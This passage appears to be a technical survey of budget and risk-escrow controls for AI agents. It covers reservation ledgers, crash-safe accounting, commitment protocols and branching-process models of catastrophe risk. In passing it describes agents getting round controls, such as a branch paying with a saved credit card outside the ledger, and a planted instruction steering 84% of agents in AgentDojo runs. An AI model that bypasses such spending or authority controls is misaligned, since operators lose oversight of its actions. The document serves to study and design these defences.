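This is the earlier exposure test, with each pending commitment now listed as a reservation. The ledger must still run the test and record the result in one atomic step.

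*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) tested the rule in a Python library that limits the resources agents use on model and tool calls. Groups of processes competed for capacity recorded in a shared database. None of the 122 groups that met the system's conditions exceeded the limit, which puts the true rate below about 2.4% with 95% confidence. Three weaker counters each overshot by a total of 280 units: one checked only after use, one used a purely local lock, and one counted only settled use. All the tests ran on one computer, so the result may not carry over to machines that lose contact with each other.

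If every charge equals its reservation, a short induction proves that the total never exceeds *B*. The total starts at zero. A new reservation has to pass the test, so it can't take the total above *B*. Settlement replaces a reservation with an equal charge, and releasing a reservation lowers the total. If some charges exceed their reservations, the total can exceed the limit by at most the sum of those excesses. A removal firm that bills $260 against a $200 reservation could put the company up to $60 over its limit.

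A purchase goes through five stages:

1. **Request.** The branch gives the ledger the dealer, the exact terms and the maximum cost.
2. **Reservation.** The ledger applies the rule and, if the request passes, sets the maximum aside.
3. **Dispatch.** The ledger records that the order may now go out, and a gateway sends it.
4. **Settlement.** The dealer's receipt arrives and the ledger records the actual charge.
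5. **Release.** The ledger makes the unused part of the reservation available again.

Suppose three branches have each found a $600 desk and the company has $1,000. The table shows the ledger after each event.

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 requests $600 | $0 | $600 | $400 | Admitted |
| Branch 2 requests $600 | $0 | $600 | $400 | Refused |
| Dealer 1 provably declines | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $600 released |
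| Branch 2 requests $600 again | $0 | $600 | $400 | Admitted |
| Dealer 2 accepts and charges $580 | $580 | $0 | $420 | $20 released |
| Branch 3 requests $600 | $580 | $0 | $420 | Refused |

The rule keeps the total within the limit, but it grants requests in the order they arrive. If branch 3 had found the best desk, the company would have bought a worse one. The parent could avoid this by collecting offers for an hour and then letting the branch with the best offer ask first.

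### Six places for each unit of credit

The table depends on the word "provably" and on nothing going wrong between the stages. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation*, by Zhu and Wang, works out what the ledger needs when machines crash, messages are lost and workers finish late. It treats a budget as a set of units, such as cents, and keeps each unit in exactly one of six places.

| Place | Meaning | Where the unit can go next |
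|---|---|---|
| Available | Its owner may reserve it or pass it on | Reserved or in transit |
| In transit | It has left one account and not yet reached another | Available, to the recipient or the sender |
| Reserved | It backs an order that can't have gone out yet | Quarantined, or back to available |
| Quarantined | It backs an order that may have gone out | Spent, forfeited, or back to available |
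| Spent | A receipt shows that the recipient charged it | Nowhere |
| Forfeited | An administrator has given up on learning the outcome | Nowhere |

If *A*, *T*, *R*, *Q*, *C* and *F* are the amounts in these places, in the same order, then

*A* + *T* + *R* + *Q* + *C* + *F* = *B*

at every moment. To prove this, Zhu and Wang show that each step takes a unit out of one place and puts it into exactly one other, in a single database transaction. A crash can therefore happen before the move or after it, but never halfway through. Repeating a step that has already happened changes nothing. The same ledger can also hold other limits, such as a number of paid calls or units of risk, but it can't convert one into another without a separate authorization.

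Counting forfeited units separately lets whoever runs the system see whether unspent money is still available. A company that appears to have spent $400 of its $1,000 may have $600 left, or it may have lost the use of that $600 because nobody could find out what happened to an order.

### Why the money moves before the message

The ledger quarantines the money before the order goes out. The table shows what a crash at each point leaves behind.

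| When the crash happens | Where the money is | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ledger saves the reservation | Available | None needed |
| After the reservation, before the order may go out | Reserved | The ledger can cancel by itself |
| After the order may go out, before the gateway sends it | Quarantined | Ask the gateway what happened |
| After the gateway sends it, before the ledger saves the result | Quarantined | Ask about the same order and don't place a new one |

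In the third case, the company can lose the use of $600 even though no order went out. If the gateway sent the order first and the ledger moved the money afterwards, a crash in between could leave a desk ordered with no money set aside for it. Zhu and Wang accept idle money to avoid this.

The table also shows why reserved and quarantined money need separate places. An operator might run a job that cancels old reservations after a crash. This is safe for reserved money because the ledger's records prove that the order never became ready to send. Running the same job on quarantined money would recreate the late-payment failure that the protocol is meant to prevent.

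The ledger also signs a permit for each order in the same transaction that quarantines the money. The gateway checks the permit before it first accepts an order, so an agent can't get an order through without a reservation.

### What counts as proof

The ledger releases quarantined money for another use only when it has terminal evidence, an authenticated statement that settles what happened to a particular order. This evidence is either a success receipt or a no-effect certificate. A success receipt identifies the purchase and the full charge, so the ledger marks that amount as spent and returns the remainder. A no-effect certificate is a statement that the recipient never accepted the order and no longer can, so the ledger returns the whole reservation.

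The second part of that certificate requires a fence. Each holder of credit has a generation number, and a fence makes the gateway refuse new orders with an older number. A fence alone doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the recipient may have accepted the order just before the fence took effect. The certificate therefore has to cover the time before the fence as well as the time after it.

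Timeouts, crashed workers, expired leases and the agent's own account of events are not terminal evidence. In the desk example, the first dealer has provably declined if its ordering system has recorded that it never accepted the order and will reject any delayed copy. An email saying the desk has sold is weaker evidence, because another clerk at the same shop might still process the original order.

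Even with good evidence, a ledger that balances can miss a purchase. Zhu and Wang list four conditions that connect it to the outside world, and show how one unit can cause overspending if any of them fails:

- Each unit has only one owner. Otherwise two branches could reserve the same money for two valid orders.
- Each order leads to at most one purchase. Otherwise a dealer could deliver two desks against one reservation.
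- The receipt reports the complete charge. Otherwise the ledger could record zero for a purchase that cost money.
- A fence takes effect before anyone reuses the money. Otherwise a delayed order and its replacement could both go through.

Under these conditions, and if every purchase passes through the gateway, the actual charges for settled purchases plus the maximum cost of all uncertain or forfeited ones never exceed *B*. A further theorem, on late completion, shows that the same money can't pay for both an old order and a new one. Suppose an order times out and the parent puts up a fence and replaces the branch. If the recipient had accepted the order before the fence, the order's money stays charged until a receipt arrives, and then only the unused remainder can go to the replacement. If the recipient hadn't accepted the order, the fence prevents the recipient from accepting it later.

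Other theorems show that no group of descendants can hold more than entered the group, that the ledger settles each order at most once, and that branches that lose contact can spend only what they already hold. All of these theorems are about an abstract model, and they apply to a working system only if each of its steps corresponds to a step in the model. Zhu and Wang have not proved this in general for their prototype.

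A model checker, a program that works through every situation a small model can reach, found no violation in 16,592 distinct states of a version with two units of credit and two actors. When the researchers changed the model to issue refunds after a timeout, the checker found a failure within four steps. They also ran ten scenarios on a prototype with separate databases for the ledger and the gateway, and killed processes nine times at awkward moments. An independently written checker found no violation in these runs, and it detected the faulty refund rule when the researchers put it back in. The runs used no language model and only one computer, and the prototype doesn't transfer credit between ledgers.

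### When nobody learns the outcome

If an order gets no reply, what the parent can do depends on the recipient, and Zhu and Wang distinguish three levels of cooperation.

The best kind of recipient records every order, answers questions about it and enforces fences, so the parent can learn the outcome once the connection returns. A second kind issues receipts but can't rule out a late acceptance, so money for an unanswered order may stay in quarantine forever. With the third kind, the only evidence is the agent's own report, and the ledger can guarantee only that its internal figures add up. A furniture dealer who takes orders by email is probably the second kind at best.

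An administrator who doesn't want to keep waiting can forfeit the money so that the case can be closed in the ledger. This doesn't change the budget, because forfeited money can't return to it even if the dealer later sends a receipt for less than the full amount.

Leases are a more convenient solution. In the system by Syed and Silaghi, a reservation expires unless the worker that made it keeps renewing it, usually at intervals of a third of the lease. If a worker crashes, its capacity becomes available again without anyone investigating. But the system guarantees that the total stays within the limit only if workers keep their leases until settlement. In two tests, the researchers suspended a worker until its lease ran out, another worker used the freed capacity, and the first worker then resumed and finished. The total exceeded the limit both times.

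In the desk example, the equivalent mistake would be returning a stopped branch's $600 to the budget while its order still stands. In general, the total can exceed *B* by up to the sum of the late charges. The system records a late charge when it can, which prevents further admissions but doesn't undo the purchase.

The library also releases a reservation when the operation it covers fails with an error. This is reasonable if the error means nothing happened, but an order that times out can also produce an error, and the dealer may have accepted it. Expiring reservations therefore suit a language model call that costs a few cents, where a small overrun is better than a blocked budget, but are a poor choice for a purchase that would use most of the budget.

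### From acceptance to confirmation

A cooperating seller can make the outcome provable. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) design a protocol to do this for an airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. The hotel makes an offer, the airline accepts, and the hotel confirms. The airline is bound only if the hotel confirms, but it can't know at that moment that it is bound because the confirmation takes time to arrive.

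The airline's ledger reserves the maximum cost and stores the acceptance in one transaction, before anything goes to the hotel. The hotel's ledger then records exactly one final outcome for that version of the offer. It either confirms and allocates the rooms, or records a closure, which rules out any later confirmation. The airline releases the reserved amount only after verifying a closure.

The proof that the money stays covered has three steps:

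1. The hotel can confirm only an acceptance that the airline has sent, and the airline reserved the money before sending it. So a reservation existed.
2. The hotel's decision can't change once it is in the ledger. If the hotel has confirmed, no valid closure exists, so the airline can't have released the reservation.
3. When the confirmation arrives, the airline moves the amount from reserved to committed in one transaction. A second copy of the message has no further effect.

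Money therefore stays reserved to cover a confirmed booking, however long the confirmation takes. It stays reserved after the hotel's deadline passes, because the hotel may have confirmed just before then. It also stays reserved after an offer is revised, because the acceptance of the earlier version may still be on its way.

In their example, the airline has a budget of 200,000 dirhams. It reserves 72,000 for 120 rooms at the first hotel, 58,000 for 100 rooms at the second and 52,000 for 80 rooms at the third, which leaves 18,000. Each hotel sees only its own deal, and only the airline's ledger contains the total. Bargaining may still leak some information. If the airline asks the first hotel for a lower price because the second made a cheaper offer, the first hotel can infer something about that offer from the price the airline names.

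Eberhardt and Habiba checked small models of two deals, with at most 576 reachable states, and found no violation. When they allowed the airline to release money after a timeout, a confirmed booking could lose its backing. They have specified the ledgers and gateways but not built them. The proof assumes that both sides' gateways are honest and that neither side loses its records.

Under this guarantee, a hotel that never answers can tie up 72,000 dirhams indefinitely. If the parties instead agreed that a confirmation counts only if it reaches the airline by Friday, the airline could release the money on Saturday. But the hotel would then face the uncertainty, because it couldn't tell whether its confirmation had arrived in time or whether it could sell the rooms to someone else.

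### A proposed format for bounded grants

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a common format for budgets of this kind. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The current version, 06, dates from September 2026 and expires on 13 March 2027. The draft is not a standard, and EMILIA Protocol, the one company behind it, may change or abandon it at any time.

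The draft combines a signed grant with a shared ledger. In its example, a procurement agent may spend up to $2,500 within 24 hours on listed actions. The signature proves what the issuer allowed but not how much remains, so all programs that use the grant must check the balance in the same ledger. If they keep separate ledgers, the operator may claim a limit for each program but not for the total.

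A reservation in this design has a deadline, as in Pollard, but the deadline applies only to sending the order. Immediately before an order goes out, the ledger checks the deadline and any revocation, then moves the amount from reserved to consumed. If the deadline passes first, the order can no longer go out, so the ledger can safely return the money. Once the order has gone out, the amount stays charged for as long as the outcome is unknown. This frees a branch's abandoned reservations without creating the problem of late workers.

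The draft is less flexible after that point. Its recovery rules return money only if the order never reached the provider. If the first dealer received the $600 order and provably declined it, the $600 would apparently stay consumed and the second branch still couldn't buy. The rules also don't return the $20 difference when a dealer charges $580. They're easier to implement than Zhu and Wang's, but they would suit purchases that nearly always go through at a known price.

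An optional emergency freeze stops new orders across the ledger, including orders that have a reservation but haven't been sent. It can't recall orders already sent. A parent can delegate part of its budget to a child, and the ledger charges the parent the full amount before registering the child. This part of the draft follows the splitting arrangement.

### Delays and outages

Escrow requires every branch to ask before it buys, but the request takes little time. In Zhu and Wang's tests, typical local requests took 10 to 12 milliseconds, including the time to start a database program. That delay would be negligible for a branch that negotiates with dealers for hours, though requests to a ledger on another continent would take longer.

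Waiting for other branches is a bigger problem. In the desk example, the second branch can't buy until the first dealer answers, and its own offer may expire in the meantime. Branches can reduce this risk by bargaining without reservations and requesting money only for an offer they could accept immediately. Each reservation then lasts only as long as the dealer takes to reply. The parent can also pay a small fee to keep the second offer open.

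The ledger is also a single point of failure. When it is unreachable, Syed and Silaghi's system refuses new work or reports that the outcome is unknown. They point out that no library can both enforce a shared limit and accept new work while its database is unavailable. During an outage, the company therefore misses some purchases but doesn't overspend. This is the right tradeoff for buying furniture, but it could be a serious problem for an agent that has to buy replacement parts for a hospital.

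Several machines can keep copies of the ledger if they agree on every change before it takes effect. The parent can also hand out small allowances in advance, as bounded counters do. If it keeps $700 and gives each furniture branch $100, each branch can still pay a deposit during an outage. Zhu and Wang suggest matching such allowances to expected demand and moving money before a planned disconnection. Larger allowances leave the parent with less for a large purchase.

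### Hoarded reservations

A branch that is faulty, slow or controlled by an attacker can block the others by reserving money it doesn't use. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their theorems don't rule this out, because hoarding never exceeds the limit. They recommend capping how much each child may reserve, limiting how often it may ask, and having a person look at large amounts that stay in quarantine for a long time.

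Caps on reservations have to be fairly generous, because a $300 cap that stops a branch from hoarding the budget also stops it from buying a $600 desk. A deadline for sending the order, as in the Internet-Draft, works better against branches that reserve money and then do nothing, but it doesn't help against a branch that sends pointless orders to dealers who never reply.

Branches can also block each other even when none of them misbehaves. Suppose two branches each need a $500 desk and $300 of chairs to furnish an office. Each reserves $500 for its desk, which uses up the $1,000, so neither can reserve money for chairs. If each branch had to request the full $800 at once, the ledger would grant one request and refuse the other before either branch had ordered anything.

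### Purchases that bypass the ledger

The most serious objection is that the ledger controls only what passes through it. A branch that finds a saved credit card in a browser can buy a desk without a reservation, and the ledger will still show $1,000. Syed and Silaghi measured how much a partial installation misses by using an independent proxy to count the agents' calls. Their library's records omitted all 120 tool calls when it covered only model calls, and all 240 model calls when it covered only tool calls.

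The seller has the same difficulty. As Eberhardt and Habiba note, a hotel's gateway can't guarantee rooms if another booking system can sell them too. The recorded price also leaves out some costs, such as those from taxes, exchange rates and later adjustments. As with splitting, the limit covers only one grant.

Escrow makes it harder for branches to bypass the gateway by paying directly, because they don't need payment details. The gateway can hold the only card and use it only for orders that have a reservation. But a branch could still accept an offer by email, so its outgoing messages would have to pass through the gateway too, which raises the same problem of recognising promises in them.

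## Escrow for the risk of irreversible harm

A ledger can set aside $600 to buy a desk, but it can't set aside an amount for publishing customers' medical records or deleting the only copy of a database, because those harms have no price and no later payment undoes them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) states the consequence for single agents as a theorem: neither reviewing an agent's actions nor being able to undo some of them can replace removing its power to cause irreversible harm.

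*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies escrow to the probability of irreversible harm. The system's operator chooses the largest acceptable chance that a task ends in catastrophe, say 5%, and a ledger holds it as a budget for all the branches.

### Free branches, charged actions

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a live payment service. It starts branches that look for the fault and write patches, and these can start branches of their own. All of them work in a copy of the code with no network access, so they can't damage the live service and don't use any of the risk allowance. They do use computing time, which needs a separate limit.

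Eventually one branch asks to deploy its patch. Wang uses "activation" for the moment when a branch receives the power to cause the harm. A governor, which runs outside the agents, first applies fixed rules about permissions and destinations. It then calculates an upper limit on the chance that this deployment causes a catastrophe, say 1%. If the remaining allowance is at least 1%, the governor debits 1% and authorizes one deployment, both in a single step. A retry needs a new debit. A request that a person has approved also needs a debit, because approval doesn't make the deployment less risky.

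Whether an action counts as an activation depends on what the company considers a catastrophe. If it considers only an outage catastrophic, a branch may read customer records in the sandbox without drawing on the escrow. If it considers any unauthorized reading of those records catastrophic, giving a branch access to them is already an activation.

The alternative is to charge each branch when it starts. With an allowance of 5% and a charge of 1%, the parent could start only five branches, even if it meant to use just one of their patches. Wang compared the two options in 200,000 simulated episodes, half of them for tuning. The parent picked the candidate with the highest score, an imperfect measure of quality, and net value included a small deduction for the computing each candidate used. Charging at the start limited the parent to five candidates, while charging at activation let it compare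 14, which raised the average net value from 0.697 to 0.737. The simulation assumed that the selected candidate was no riskier than the others, which may be untrue of a patch that scores well because it makes bolder changes.

### Why the total chance stays within the allowance

Number the activations in the order the governor approves them. Let *Hᵢ* be the event that activation *i* causes a catastrophe, *dᵢ* the debit for it and *a* the whole allowance. The governor sets *dᵢ* just before the activation, using everything it knows by then. The bound needs two conditions:

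P(*Hᵢ* | history before *i*) ≤ *dᵢ* for every *i*, and *d₁* + *d₂* + … ≤ *a* in every run.

The proof has three steps:

1. The chance that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so P(any catastrophe) ≤ P(*H₁*) + P(*H₂*) + ….
2. P(*Hᵢ*) is the average of P(*Hᵢ* | history) over all the histories that could come before activation *i*. Each of these is at most the debit in that history, so P(*Hᵢ*) is at most the average debit, E[*dᵢ*].
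3. The sum is therefore at most E[*d₁* + *d₂* + …], which is at most *a* because the debits never exceed *a* in any run.

The allowance covers the risk however the branches' failures are related, because no step assumes that they are independent. For five deployments with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9% if their failures are independent, 1% if a single hidden fault would make all five fail together, and 5% if no two can fail together.

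The history in the first condition includes the reasons for choosing this branch, and those can change the risk. In Wang's counterexample, half the candidates are harmless and the other half each have a risk of 2*r*. A monitor that reports *r* for every candidate is right on average. But if the parent handles the easy cases in the sandbox and sends only the difficult ones to the governor, and the difficult ones are the risky half, every activation has twice the reported risk. With *r* = 1%, five activations use up the 5% allowance but have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, if their failures are independent.

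Like a spending limit, the allowance covers only one grant, so a company that allows a 5% risk for each of twenty tasks has no guarantee about their combined risk.

### When authority multiplies

An activated branch may start further branches that also request authority. To show how this affects risk when no ledger prevents it, Wang uses a branching process, a standard model of a population in which each member has a random number of offspring.

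Suppose each branch with authority creates *c* sandbox candidates on average, and each candidate independently receives authority with probability *s*. The average number of children with authority is then

*m* = *cs*,

which Wang calls the authority reproduction number. A system that creates three candidates per branch and gives authority to one in six has *m* = 0.5, so it can search widely while authority tends to die out.

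Let *e* be the chance that an activated branch itself causes a catastrophe, and *x* the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the tree that starts from it. The tree is free of catastrophe only if the first branch causes none, which has probability 1 − *e*, and the same holds for the tree below each child. Each child starts a tree just like the whole one, so with *k* children the second condition has probability (1 − *x*)*ᵏ*. The average of this over the possible numbers of children is *G*(1 − *x*), where *G*(*z*) = E[*zᴷ*] is the generating function of the number of children *K*. This gives

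1 − *x* = (1 − *e*) *G*(1 − *x*).

The multiplication requires the harm in each branch to be independent of the number of children and of harm elsewhere. If the number of children has a Poisson distribution, the equation becomes

1 − *x* = (1 − *e*) exp(−*mx*).

Solving it numerically gives these chances of at least one catastrophe:

| Reproduction number *m* | Risk per activation 0.1% | Risk per activation 0.001% |
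|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 4.41% | 0.45% |
| 1.5 | 58.4% | 58.3% |

Making each activation a hundred times safer reduces the overall risk by a factor of about a hundred in the first row and ten in the second, but has almost no effect in the third. When *e* is small, *x* is close to *e*/(1 − *m*) for *m* below 1 and, with Poisson offspring, close to √(2*e*) for *m* = 1. For *e* = 0.1%, the square root gives 4.47%, slightly above the exact solution. When *m* is above 1, the line of authority may continue forever, and if it does, even a tiny risk per activation eventually leads to a catastrophe. With *m* = 1.5, the chance that the line never ends is 58.3%.

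In Wang's benchmark, each activation carries a risk of 0.5%, and the overall risk is 1.23% at *m* = 0.6, 9.68% at *m* = 1 and 51.86% at *m* = 1.4. The equation above reproduces all three overall risks.

Real agents don't run forever. If the runtime allows ten generations after the first branch, a system with *m* = 1.5 has about 171 activations on average. If each activation has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is at most 17.1%, well below 58% but far above the 0.2% for *m* = 0.5. Real branches also share models and tools, so their failures aren't independent. If a shared defect has probability *γ* and always leads to catastrophe, the risk can't fall below *γ*, however small *m* is. Wang therefore presents the model as a diagnostic tool and relies on the ledger for the guarantee.

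A designer can still use the model to choose how often to grant authority. If each activation debits *d*, the expected total debit is *d*/(1 − *m*), which stays within the allowance *a* when *m* ≤ 1 − *d*/*a*. With debits of 1% and an allowance of 5%, *m* should be at most 0.8. Some runs will have many more activations than average, and the ledger will refuse requests in those runs.

### Charging for losses that remain

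The Irreversibility Budget, which Mohammadi tested on purchasing agents, also charges for an action before it happens, but it bases the charge on the size of the loss. A pricing service outside the agents estimates how much of the loss would remain after refunds, repairs and other remedies. The amount is uncertain, so the charge is a high estimate that the actual loss exceeds in only 5% of cases. The service identifies the type of action from the tool and the request and ignores the agent's description.

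In the simulation, the charge for a purchase is 52% of its price, although the average loss is 25%. A $40,000 order therefore uses $20,800 of the budget. Before the order goes out, the system checks the charge against the ledgers of the agent, its workflow, and the tenant (the organization that owns the agents and workflows). If the charge fits in all three ledgers, the system reserves it in all of them in one indivisible step. Otherwise it refuses the order and reserves nothing. The workflow ledger prevents one workflow from using up the budget it shares with others. In a test with a rogue workflow, an innocent one got 48% of its work through when they shared a single ledger, and 89% when each workflow had its own limit.

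The design refunds a charge if the agent cancels the action or the system successfully reverses its effects. A missing reply, as with an unanswered order, doesn't justify a refund. Mohammadi's simulation didn't include refunds, so it didn't test how well they would resist manipulation. Refunds make sense for losses, because a successful reversal leaves less to lose. Refunding Wang's debits after every harmless deployment would invalidate the bound, because the agent could then make 100 deployments in a row with a 1% risk each. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%.

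Mohammadi's ledger guarantees that total charges stay within the budget under four assumptions:

- No agent can act under another's name.
- Every part of the system works from the same up-to-date balance.
- Repeating a reservation or confirmation has no further effect.
- The charges come from trusted specifications of each action.

Keeping actual losses within the budget also requires the charges to be correct. When they were, losses stayed within the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 48% of it. With a thousand agents instead of fifty, individual limits alone allowed losses of 48 times the tolerance. The budget still kept losses within the tolerance, but it admitted only 14% of the purchases that followed the price alert, and later ordinary purchases had to wait until the budget was renewed.

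The margin disappears if many remedies fail at once. The budget has room for twelve $40,000 orders. If the company recovers 75% of each, it loses $120,000 in total, but if recovery falls to 25%, it loses $360,000 while the ledger still shows $249,600. When Mohammadi simulated such a fall in recovery, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Shared causes of failure seem common in practice. In runs from the AgentDojo collection, a single planted instruction led, on average, 84% of agents working on different tasks to take the same outside action, and branches of one agent have even more in common than those agents did.

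A charge that ignores the worst 5% of cases is also unsuitable for rare catastrophes. If an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying a database and otherwise does no harm, the loss is zero in more than 95% of cases, so the charge is zero and the ledger would allow any number of such actions. Mohammadi chose this measure because operators know it, and mentions expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, as an alternative. Wang's debits avoid this problem, but only if someone knows the probability of the loss.

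### Who can supply the estimate

Neither guarantee provides a way to produce sound risk estimates. Wang assumes the estimates are valid, and Mohammadi says the central open problem is estimating risk conservatively while accounting for shared causes.

The agents themselves are poor judges. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of the solutions worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Second opinions would have helped little. When the three models made predictions before any work began, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. All three models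 now have successors, which may do better.

Training can reduce the error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict whether it would complete simulated household tasks. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. But the model mainly learned which tasks were hard, and it was worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. A governor that compares branches needs to make that distinction, because all the branches are attempts at one task. An error of several percentage points is also far too large when the whole allowance is 5%.

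Statistical guarantees are more reliable, but they require conditions that irreversible actions rarely meet. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies a method that uses test cases to set a threshold for accepting a model's answers, so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a target. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the test cases. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to a second dataset where the model's error rate was above the target, the method missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

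*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) drops that assumption. Its guarantee holds while the model keeps changing and the system chooses which answers to release, which deals with much of the selection problem in Wang's counterexample. However, an automatic checker has to judge the answers as they come, and the bound is loosest when the system has released only a few. The paper's main example tolerates failures in 5% of a hospital assistant's released answers. In a deployment, a simulation could act as the checker, but only for the kinds of failure it reproduces.

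Failure-free tests provide evidence slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of catastrophe per activation is below 0.1%, a company would need 2,995 independent trials under realistic conditions without a failure. For a risk of one in a million, it would need about three million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, notes that some systems must be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free operation alone would take more testing than is feasible.

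Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from fewer tests. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, an assumption that attackers have a strong incentive to break.

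A governor could instead consider several theories about what an action will do and use the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tests such a rule in simulation. The results depended strongly on the rule's settings. With some settings, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time.

Even a careful estimate may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

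P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the governor calculates a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.2%, so the debit should be twice the calculated risk. If the governor had calculated a risk of one in a million, with the same chance of a flaw, the debit should be about 0.1%, a thousand times the calculated risk. Very small debits are therefore hard to justify, even when the calculated risk is very small.

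### Working with poor estimates

If the true risk of each activation is at most *k* times its debit, the same three steps in Wang's proof show that the overall chance of catastrophe is at most *ka*. A company that wants to keep that chance to at most 5% and thinks its estimates could be ten times too low can set the allowance to 0.5%. With debits of 0.1%, its branches could then make five deployments per task. The company still has to justify the factor of ten, and one in seven of those misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues was off by more than that.

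A budget can also work without probabilities. Sahoo (2026) proposed one for military AI agents in *The Controllability Trap*, which used the name "irreversibility budget" before Mohammadi did. Each tool call gets a score between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is. When an agent's total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop until a person authorizes it to continue. A group of agents also has a joint limit. In Sahoo's example, eight drones may each use 5 points but only 25 between them, so they can't all reach their own limits. The scores don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, and an action scored too low could still cause one, but the budget limits how much irreversible action the drones can take before a person reviews the situation.
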